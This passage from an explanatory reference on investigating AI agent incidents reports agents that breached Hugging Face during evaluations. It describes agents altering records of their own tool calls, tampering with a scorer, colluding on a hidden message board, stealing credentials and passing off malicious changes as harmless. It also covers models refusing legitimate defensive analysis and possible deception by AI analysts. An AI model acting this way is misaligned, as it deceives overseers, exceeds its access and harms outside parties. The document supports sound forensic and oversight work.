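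A large share of the agents, including all the central coordinators the team had identified, stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and nobody has explained why. Activity fell sharply afterwards, but the agents had also found little about the scorer, so it is unclear how far the attack was already slowing down. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

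OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the team's report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, except in the places they mark. They acknowledge considering how their report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators, but they stand by what they wrote.

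Their agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's response, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI had engaged as an adviser, validated OpenAI's key findings. Evidence about the full extent of the damage therefore still comes largely from the two companies involved, with HiddenLayer's files as a partial check.

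### The warnings before July

OpenAI was slow to publish a detailed account. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures at the end of July. OpenAI gave more detail at a security conference on 5 August, where, according to Fortune (2026), it traced the origins of the breach to 7 May. Its written report followed three weeks later and begins with an event on 8 May. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI still had not disclosed some things.

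Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concluded from the report that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. According to the report, responders to a security alert on 27 June traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The Artifactory server failed on 4 July, and the next day OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the server offline, made some fixes and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board running on 8 July.

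OpenAI says the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for incident response at the time. Its own responders had identified the board in June, so the information evidently did not reach those leaders, and the report does not make clear why. Stopping the evaluations until OpenAI had dealt with the board would probably have prevented the July intrusion, so the decision to continue passes the but-for test.

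The known history may also be incomplete. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported on 16 September that researchers had found OpenAI's agents hijacking Hugging Face accounts and probing the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI had already disclosed that agents used other people's Hugging Face credentials that month, once to look for a file and once to create a repository, and said it had no evidence linking the later episode to the July breach. Probing the site for vulnerabilities goes further than either of those uses. If the researchers are right, Wijk and colleagues' investigation, which starts in late June, begins too late to show how the agents first came to target Hugging Face.

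## How reliable are AI models as analysts of agent records?

Nobody could have read all the evidence from the July 2026 intrusion in a reasonable time. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or roughly 50 hours of reading, and many of the 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied were several times longer. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all once would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work. Hugging Face's log was shorter, but most of the actions in it "went nowhere", according to Fortune (2026), and an investigator has to examine the actions to find out which ones did.

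Both investigations therefore had AI models read the records, and the people in charge saw mainly what the models selected. Any mistake the models made could end up in the published reconstruction.

### When hosted models refuse the evidence

Hugging Face first tried commercial models hosted by their providers. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable, and the safeguards treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one.

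Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Its analysis agents built the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days, but it gives no error rate. According to the summary that Schneier reproduces, the model also helped decipher most of the encrypted payloads. Those results are mostly easy to check, because a wrong key would normally have produced gibberish, but there is no similar check for whether the model mistook a real action for a decoy.

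Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, inside Hugging Face's systems. The company could not have known at the time that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, and sending the log to one of OpenAI's hosted models would have given OpenAI the evidence.

OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record. Wijk and colleagues had trouble with OpenAI's cyber safeguards too, until OpenAI let them use GPT-5.6 Sol with the safeguards removed. The investigators could therefore use their main tool only with permission from the company they were investigating.

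Older AI models also refused some defensive work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests students made to AI models while defending computer systems in a competition. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of all requests, 18.9% of those about incident response and 34.3% of those about malware. They refused none about log analysis, which seems to conflict with Hugging Face's experience. The reason may be that Hugging Face's log was full of attack vocabulary, while the students' log questions contained little of it.

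Explaining that the work was authorised did not help. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned it more often in sensitive requests, which could explain some of the gap, but refusals fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the statement from the same requests. The models may have learned to associate such statements with attempts to trick them. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can also make the opposite error and accept malicious requests whose purpose is disguised.

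When a model refuses a request, a person can reword it, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous agent may fail silently and report the task as complete. If an agent were reviewing a thousand transcripts, any passages it refused to analyze would probably be the ones with the most attack material. SANS Internet Storm Center advises security teams to test their chosen model on real malicious files before an incident and to keep an open-weight model available.

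### The errors METR and Redwood found

Wijk and colleagues spent most of their $400,000 in credits on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of 12 kinds of behaviour, such as tampering with transcripts or deceiving humans, the model read every transcript in sections. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a report. The researchers checked selected passages themselves, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow.

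They describe several errors that took them some time to notice. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

An early sweep for deception also missed that agents had altered the records of their own tool calls. A later sweep designed to detect these alterations found clear evidence of them in 96 transcripts, but missed those made by the agent that had founded the message board. Wijk and colleagues therefore expect the true number to be somewhat higher.

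False alarms were a problem when the behaviour was rare. A sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The conclusion that agents hardly ever considered it still holds, provided the sweep missed few real cases.

Some results depended heavily on how the behavior was defined. One classifier found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

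The most worrying error for a forensic investigation was that GPT-5.6 Sol often described events from the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled the change as harmless diagnostics. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second GPT-5.6 Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. An investigator who treated this review as an independent second opinion would have reached a less accurate conclusion.

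Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. Both claims seem right, so findings that people checked directly deserve more trust than those that rest on a model's summary.

### When the analyst took part in the incident

As the analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol was assessing other copies of itself and a research model from the same developer. Agents running on these two models had attacked Hugging Face. Of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger set, 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

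A model that tends to treat approval from other agents as permission may not flag the same reasoning in a transcript. This could bias the results without any intent to deceive. The second review of the malicious change looks like an example, although a model from another developer might have made the same mistake.

Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out deliberate deception by the model. It had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and they worried that reading about this cooperation might make it more likely to collude again. They noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have detected any. They could check for an invented finding by looking up the passage it cited, but to find omissions they would have had to read the transcripts they were using the model to avoid reading.

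Reassuring findings are the most vulnerable to this problem. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that agents reasoned about hiding from humans only rarely and weakly. OpenAI's researchers said their own monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable so far, but OpenAI is the company under investigation.

There was already reason for caution about this model. In June, METR (2026) had estimated how long a software task it could complete. According to eWeek (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classed as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A model that takes shortcuts on a test might also take them when told to search every transcript exhaustively.

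OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used AI monitors to search the models' past reasoning and actions. It used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. This is a sensible way to find more cases of a known problem, but it provides little assurance about problems that nobody had thought to look for.

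### What controlled tests have found

A model's error rate is hard to measure in a real investigation because nobody has a complete list of correct answers. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built 51 scenarios from computer activity logs in which they knew what had happened. Some logs came from attacks they simulated in a laboratory, and others from a large public dataset.

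In one task, five models from 2025 read logs in portions and had to decide whether each log showed an attack. The table shows the results for logs that software had first condensed.

| Model | Laboratory attacks found | Harmless portions flagged | Public-dataset attacks found | Harmless portions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 |
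| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 |

An attack counted as found if the model flagged any portion of its log, so a model that flagged everything would have found every attack. The two Gemini models flagged nearly everything, which makes their perfect detection nearly worthless. Llama 4 Maverick made no mistakes on the laboratory logs but flagged 17% of the harmless portions from the public dataset, so an error rate measured on one set of logs may not apply to another.

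Results also depended on what the models were asked to find. On the public dataset, GPT-5 found both thefts of data without a false alarm, but it found only 1 of 19 cases in which an attacker moved from one machine to another, while the best model found 7. Such movement was central to the Hugging Face intrusion.

When a model correctly identified an attack, its explanation was usually accurate. The false alarms tended to involve unusual names or high volumes of activity, and AI agents often produce both during ordinary work.

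*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found similarly uneven results across types of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.51% on medium-difficulty malware analysis, while DeepSeek-Reasoner and o3-mini scored below 50%. Analysing copies of a computer's memory was particularly difficult for models.

Newer models would probably do better on both benchmarks. But neither tests whether a model can judge conduct across millions of tokens of an agent's reasoning, as Wijk and colleagues needed. The failure-attribution tests discussed earlier come closer to that task, and scores on them are low for long runs. Anand and colleagues also did not include attacks designed to deceive the model that reads the log. An attacker who expects an AI analyst could plant instructions for it in the records.

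### Checking the analyst's work

An investigator can't remove these errors but can measure many of them. The following procedure draws on what Wijk and colleagues did and on where their analysis went wrong.

1. Write down what counts as a case, then have people read random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged material, without showing them the model's verdict. If the transcripts are too long, sample passages.
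2. Plant cases with known answers among the records and see how many the model finds. Include harmless ones that look suspicious.
3. Repeat the analysis with a model from another developer, preferably one that had no part in the incident. People should read the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree, because different models can make the same mistake.
4. Require an exact passage for every claim. Software can confirm that the passage exists, and a person can read what surrounds it to judge whether it supports the claim.
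5. Publish the error rates with the findings, along with the number of passages the model refused or failed to process.

Testing against known answers is most useful when the test cases are as hard as the real ones. Wijk and colleagues tested their estimates of when each action happened by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from the known times around it. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tended to be close together, so the test mostly covered easy cases, and the worst estimate was still about nine hours off. The 20 exact times from OpenAI were a useful addition because half of them were for actions that otherwise had no known time.

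An AI agent's failure to find something is weak evidence that it is absent. Early in the investigation, an analysis agent tried to identify who wrote 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and found three authors in the transcripts available at the time. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more carefully and found six.

### An example with 96 flagged transcripts

Suppose a classifier flags 96 of 1,300 transcripts for altered tool calls, as in the real sweep. The rest of this example is invented, including the reading time of about an hour per transcript. Investigators read a random 40 of the 96 flagged transcripts and find altered calls in 34. They also read a random 200 of the 1,204 unflagged transcripts and find altered calls in 4.

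real cases among the flagged = 96 × 34/40 ≈ 82

real cases among the unflagged = 1,204 × 4/200 ≈ 24

estimated total = 82 + 24 = 106

About 14 of the 96 flagged transcripts are false alarms, and the classifier found only about 77% of the real cases (82 of 106). The number flagged is close to the number of real cases only because the false alarms partly offset the missed cases.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged transcripts. The 95% Wilson interval for 4 in 200 is about 0.8% to 5.0%, so the classifier could have missed 9 to 61 cases. Combining this with the interval for the flagged sample, as in the calculation for the reruns, gives a total of about 86 to 143. Reading the other 56 flagged transcripts would hardly narrow that range at the top, so the investigators should spend any extra time on unflagged ones.

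A small sample can be falsely reassuring. If the investigators had read only 30 unflagged transcripts and found no altered calls, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of unflagged transcripts with altered calls would still be about 10%, or more than 100 transcripts.

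## How is the evidence preserved and made fit for a court or regulator?

Every method so far relies on the investigator having the records as they stood when the agent acted. In a dispute over the 48,200 euros, the bank or the agent's developer could question whether the records are still in that state. The investigator therefore has to show where each record came from and that nobody has changed it since.

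### Established practice

Digital forensics had rules for preserving evidence long before AI agents existed. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) advises investigators to collect evidence before analysing it, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. On an ordinary computer, the order is the processor's cache and memory, temporary files, the disk, logs on other machines, and finally archived backups. The investigator makes an exact copy of the disk, leaves it untouched, and works on a second copy, because analysis can change file dates.

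They also suggest computing a checksum of each item. If a file's cryptographic hash still matches the one recorded at collection, the file has almost certainly not changed. Their list of tools includes a program for computing SHA-1 hashes. Researchers broke SHA-1 in 2017 by producing two different files with the same hash, so investigators now generally use SHA-256.

The chain of custody is the written history of each item of evidence: who found it, where and when, who has held or examined it since, and how they stored and transferred it. If an investigator sends transcripts to a hosted AI model for analysis, that belongs in the history too, because another company then has a copy.

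The two formal standards mentioned at the start, NIST SP 800-86 and ISO/IEC 27037, largely overlap. NIST divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting, while the ISO standard focuses on identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving evidence.

### What disappears first

The order of collection needs some changes for agents. The most fragile evidence is in the scaffolding's working memory, which holds the current context, queued tasks and unfinished sub-agents. The agent's saved memory and the retrieval index (the searchable store of documents it draws on) come next, because another run may change either.

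Logs on other machines are low on Brezinski and Killalea's list, but they may be urgent when the failure involves an agent. Fortuna warns in *When the AI lies to its own logs* that relevant data in many deployments expires after 7 to 30 days. He gives no source for those figures, though they are close to the retention periods for login records and model requests described earlier. An investigator therefore has to track both what the agent's next step will overwrite and what will expire on a fixed date.

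### The first day

Suppose the company discovers the fraud on Friday afternoon, while the purchasing agent is still working on other jobs. A reasonable sequence would be:

1. Ask the bank to recall the payment and to keep its login and payment records.
2. Pause the agents without shutting them down, by suspending the machine they run on or blocking all their tool calls.
3. Record each credential's identifier, owner, permissions and open sessions, but not the password or key itself. Then revoke it.
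4. Copy the live state: the contexts, the queued tasks and any temporary files.
5. Copy the saved memory, the retrieval index, the payee record and the attachment, and stop any automatic job that cleans or rebuilds them.
6. Save the transcripts, system prompts, tool definitions, scaffolding code, model version and settings.
7. Ask the mail, login and model providers to hold their records, and ask the model provider whether that version of the model will remain available.
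8. Hash everything, note the error in each machine's clock, and start the custody record.

Several people can do these steps at once, and the requests to outside parties should go out as early as possible.

Anyone who wants an explanation from the agent should question it in a copy of the session, because questions and answers in the original become part of the agent's context. A long exchange could also cause the scaffolding to replace earlier steps with a summary, and the agent might save its explanation as a memory.

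### When containment destroys evidence

Many of the usual ways to stop an incident also change the evidence. When organisations suspect an injected instruction, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises them to block or strip out the malicious content and add temporary safeguards. In the payment case, deleting the fraudster's email would remove the original attachment, and adding a rule to the system prompt would mean later reruns tested a different agent. The company can avoid both problems by moving the email to quarantine and saving the old prompt before changing it.

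Cutting off the network can destroy or alter evidence. Brezinski and Killalea warn that some malicious programs wipe evidence when they lose their connection. An agent may not do this, but if it is still running, it will receive error messages and may try to work around them, which adds new actions to the record. Pausing the agent before cutting off the network avoids this.

Revoking a credential usually does little damage to the evidence if the company keeps a record of the credential. For example, Hugging Face and OpenAI could still match two stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

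The Isle of Man centre says containment should be reversible and prioritize stopping ongoing harm. That priority seems right. If an agent is still sending money to a fraudster, the company should revoke its access at once and accept the loss of some evidence. If the agent has finished, as here, the company can take a few minutes to copy its state with little risk of further harm.

### Traces on the user's own computer

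Coding and desktop agents often leave evidence on the machine where they run. Claude Code and Codex, for example, save each session as a text file in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. Other files list the agent's standing instructions, permissions and available tools. Investigators can compare these files with the code repository's history, the dates on changed files and, if the agent used a browser, the browser's history.

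Looking at such evidence carelessly can destroy it. By default, Claude Code has deleted sessions at startup once they have been inactive for 30 days. An investigator who opened the program to read an old session could therefore erase it, so the session folder needs to be copied first.

Published forensic studies of particular agent products are still scarce, but Gruber and Hilgert's work on OpenClaw shows that the same request can leave different traces. If an investigator finds no scheduled job on the machine, the agent may still have set a reminder by editing the file of periodic tasks. An empty command history also proves little, because the shells that agents use to run commands often don't save one.

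Unlike a bank's records, a local transcript can often be edited by the user, and by the agent itself if it can edit files on the machine. Fortuna points out that an injected instruction could tell an agent to suppress or falsify its log entries. The remedy is to have separate software write the log somewhere the agent has no permission to change anything.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry gets a code computed from its own text and the previous entry's code:

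code 1 = hash(entry 1)

code 2 = hash(code 1 + entry 2)

code 3 = hash(code 2 + entry 3)

Here are three entries from the agents' log in the payment case. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Logged event | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:05, sub-agent downloads the attachment | a41f |
| 2 | 10:03:40, main agent changes the payee's account to one ending in 4471 | 7c09 |
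| 3 | 10:04:40, main agent pays 48,200 euros | e2b8 |

Suppose someone edits entry 2 to show a different account. The hash of the edited entry is no longer 7c09, so a check fails. If the person also replaces that hash, entry 3 fails, because its hash depends on the old one. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from entry 2 onward so that the chain passes every check.

The company can close this gap by regularly sending the latest code to an outside witness, such as an auditor or a timestamping service, which learns nothing about the contents of the log. If the witness holds e2b8 and the company's chain now has a different code at entry 3, somebody has rewritten the log. The witness's copy also shows whether someone has cut off the end of the chain. But the protection starts only when the code leaves the company. If the company sent codes at 10:00 and 11:00, anyone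 in control of the log would have had most of an hour to rewrite all three entries undetected.

Even a perfect, witnessed chain preserves whatever the software wrote, including errors. The agent's clock in this case was 90 seconds slow, so the chain would preserve three wrong times. The log also omits the 1-euro payment that the bank recorded between entries 2 and 3. The software never wrote an entry for that payment, so the log has no broken code or gap in the numbering, and the omission shows up only when the log is compared with the bank's record.

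AgentTrace, an open-source tool for investigating agent incidents, checks hash chains and looks for gaps in sequence and time. Its description rightly separates "nothing was edited" from "nothing is missing". The tool also signs its list of evidence using HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check a signature. Anyone able to check the list could therefore forge it, so a public-key signature would be better for evidence that an opponent needs to verify. AgentTrace is at version 0.1.0, and its tests use only synthetic data.

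Storing hashes instead of prompts to protect privacy can leave investigators without the text they need. The Isle of Man centre suggests storing a hash of each prompt, with the time, user and model, if the full text is too sensitive. An investigator who already has a suspected prompt can check whether it matches the hash, but nobody can recover an unknown prompt that way. In the payment case, investigators could not recover the planted sentence from such a log.

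### Giving a reconstruction as expert evidence

The investigator's conclusion about causes is an opinion, so authenticating the log is not enough to make that conclusion admissible. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert opinions. The side offering the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

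The Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert* lists factors judges can consider when assessing a method: whether it can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, whether there are standards for using it, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. A method doesn't have to satisfy all of them.

The reruns in the payment case would do fairly well because another expert could repeat them and the results come with a confidence interval. They would do worse on standards and general acceptance, since the published methods are only a year or two old. An opponent could also object that the restored state was incomplete, or that nobody can check the result because the developer has withdrawn the model. An opinion that rested only on an AI model's choice of the decisive step would be much easier to exclude, because such choices are often wrong on long runs.

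Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on AI, but the law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees a gap when the witness is not an expert (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). No rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The purchasing manager might likewise testify that the agent admitted ignoring the payment policy, and the court would hear the agent's explanation of its own behavior without any evidence that such explanations are reliable.

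### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Proposed Rule 707, which is not in force, would fill this gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to AI output offered without an expert. The committee responsible for the rule redrafted it in May 2026, after public comment closed in February, but did not recommend adopting it (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI produced its output, with exceptions for other proof such as convincing validation tests.

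The committee wanted to hear from technical experts before going further. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

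The draft is still a useful guide to what a judge may ask. Under its explanatory note, courts should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce its output. They should also consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. An investigator who used a model to read a thousand transcripts could answer part of this with error rates from samples that people had checked.

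The note also distinguishes authenticity from reliability. Under an existing rule, a certificate can establish that a record came from a particular computer process, but the other side can still argue that the information in it is wrong. They can make the same argument about a log with an intact hash chain.

### Reporting causes to a European regulator

Article 73 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets a lower threshold for causation than a court would. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days for a death, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first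 report may be incomplete.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) applies the but-for test to this link, and a probable link is enough. Indirect causes also count, such as a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. The provider doesn't need to know which document or agent started the chain, so it can report long before it could give the kind of explanation discussed in this reference.

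Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to the draft guidance, such alterations include updating software, changing configurations, modifying logs and disabling monitoring tools. The article does not mention waiting for approval, so an urgent fix need not be delayed for long.

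Sources differ on when this duty begins. The page at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, the same postponed dates as for the Act's logging duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the classification of high-risk systems to those later dates but did not change the start date of Article 73. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, the bank's dates seem right in practice.

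Under the same regulation, some reports go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly when one company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate reporting duty. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, published by act legal, lists a five-day limit under that duty for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks.

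The payment case would probably not be reportable under Article 73. A purchasing agent is unlikely to be high-risk, and the draft guidance on serious harm to property is mostly about damage to things, not money sent to the wrong account.

### Stating the findings link by link

Reporting each link in the causal chain separately is clearer than a single statement that "the planted sentence caused the loss", which hides that some links have much better support than others. There seems to be no standard confidence scale for agent investigations, so the report has to define its own. In this example, "high" means different kinds of evidence agree and the known rival explanations conflict with at least one record. "Moderate" means the evidence favours the finding but a realistic rival remains, and "low" means the finding is merely consistent with the evidence.

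Suppose the investigator has the complete log, the mail server's and bank's records, and the results of the 40 reruns, but not the accounting software's own log.

| Finding | Evidence | Main rival explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attachment contained the false account number | The company's copy and the mail server's copy have the same hash | Someone replaced both copies | High |
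| The sub-agent took the number from the attachment | The number appears nowhere else in its model request | The sub-agent invented the same number | High |
| The main agent changed the payee because of the summary | The handoff identifier, the summary in its context, and the arguments of its tool call | An employee using the same login had already made the change | Moderate |
| The planted sentence led to the payment | Wrong payments in 17 of 20 reruns with the sentence and 1 of 20 without it, plus the account number in each record | The agents would have paid the wrong account anyway | High |
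| The main agent sent the 1-euro payment | The bank's record shows the login and the account | The accounting software sent it automatically | Low |
| The sub-agent mistook the number for an established fact | Its summary gives no source | It copied the number without assessing it | Low |

The fourth finding can be stronger than the third because the reruns test the whole path from the summary to the payment, without having to establish each step separately. Without the reruns, the uncertainty in each step would compound. If a conclusion required three independent links, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right would be about 86% (0.95³).

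The report should also name the record most likely to change each uncertain finding. For the third and fifth, that is the accounting software's log. For the last, even the sub-agent's full written reasoning might not settle it.
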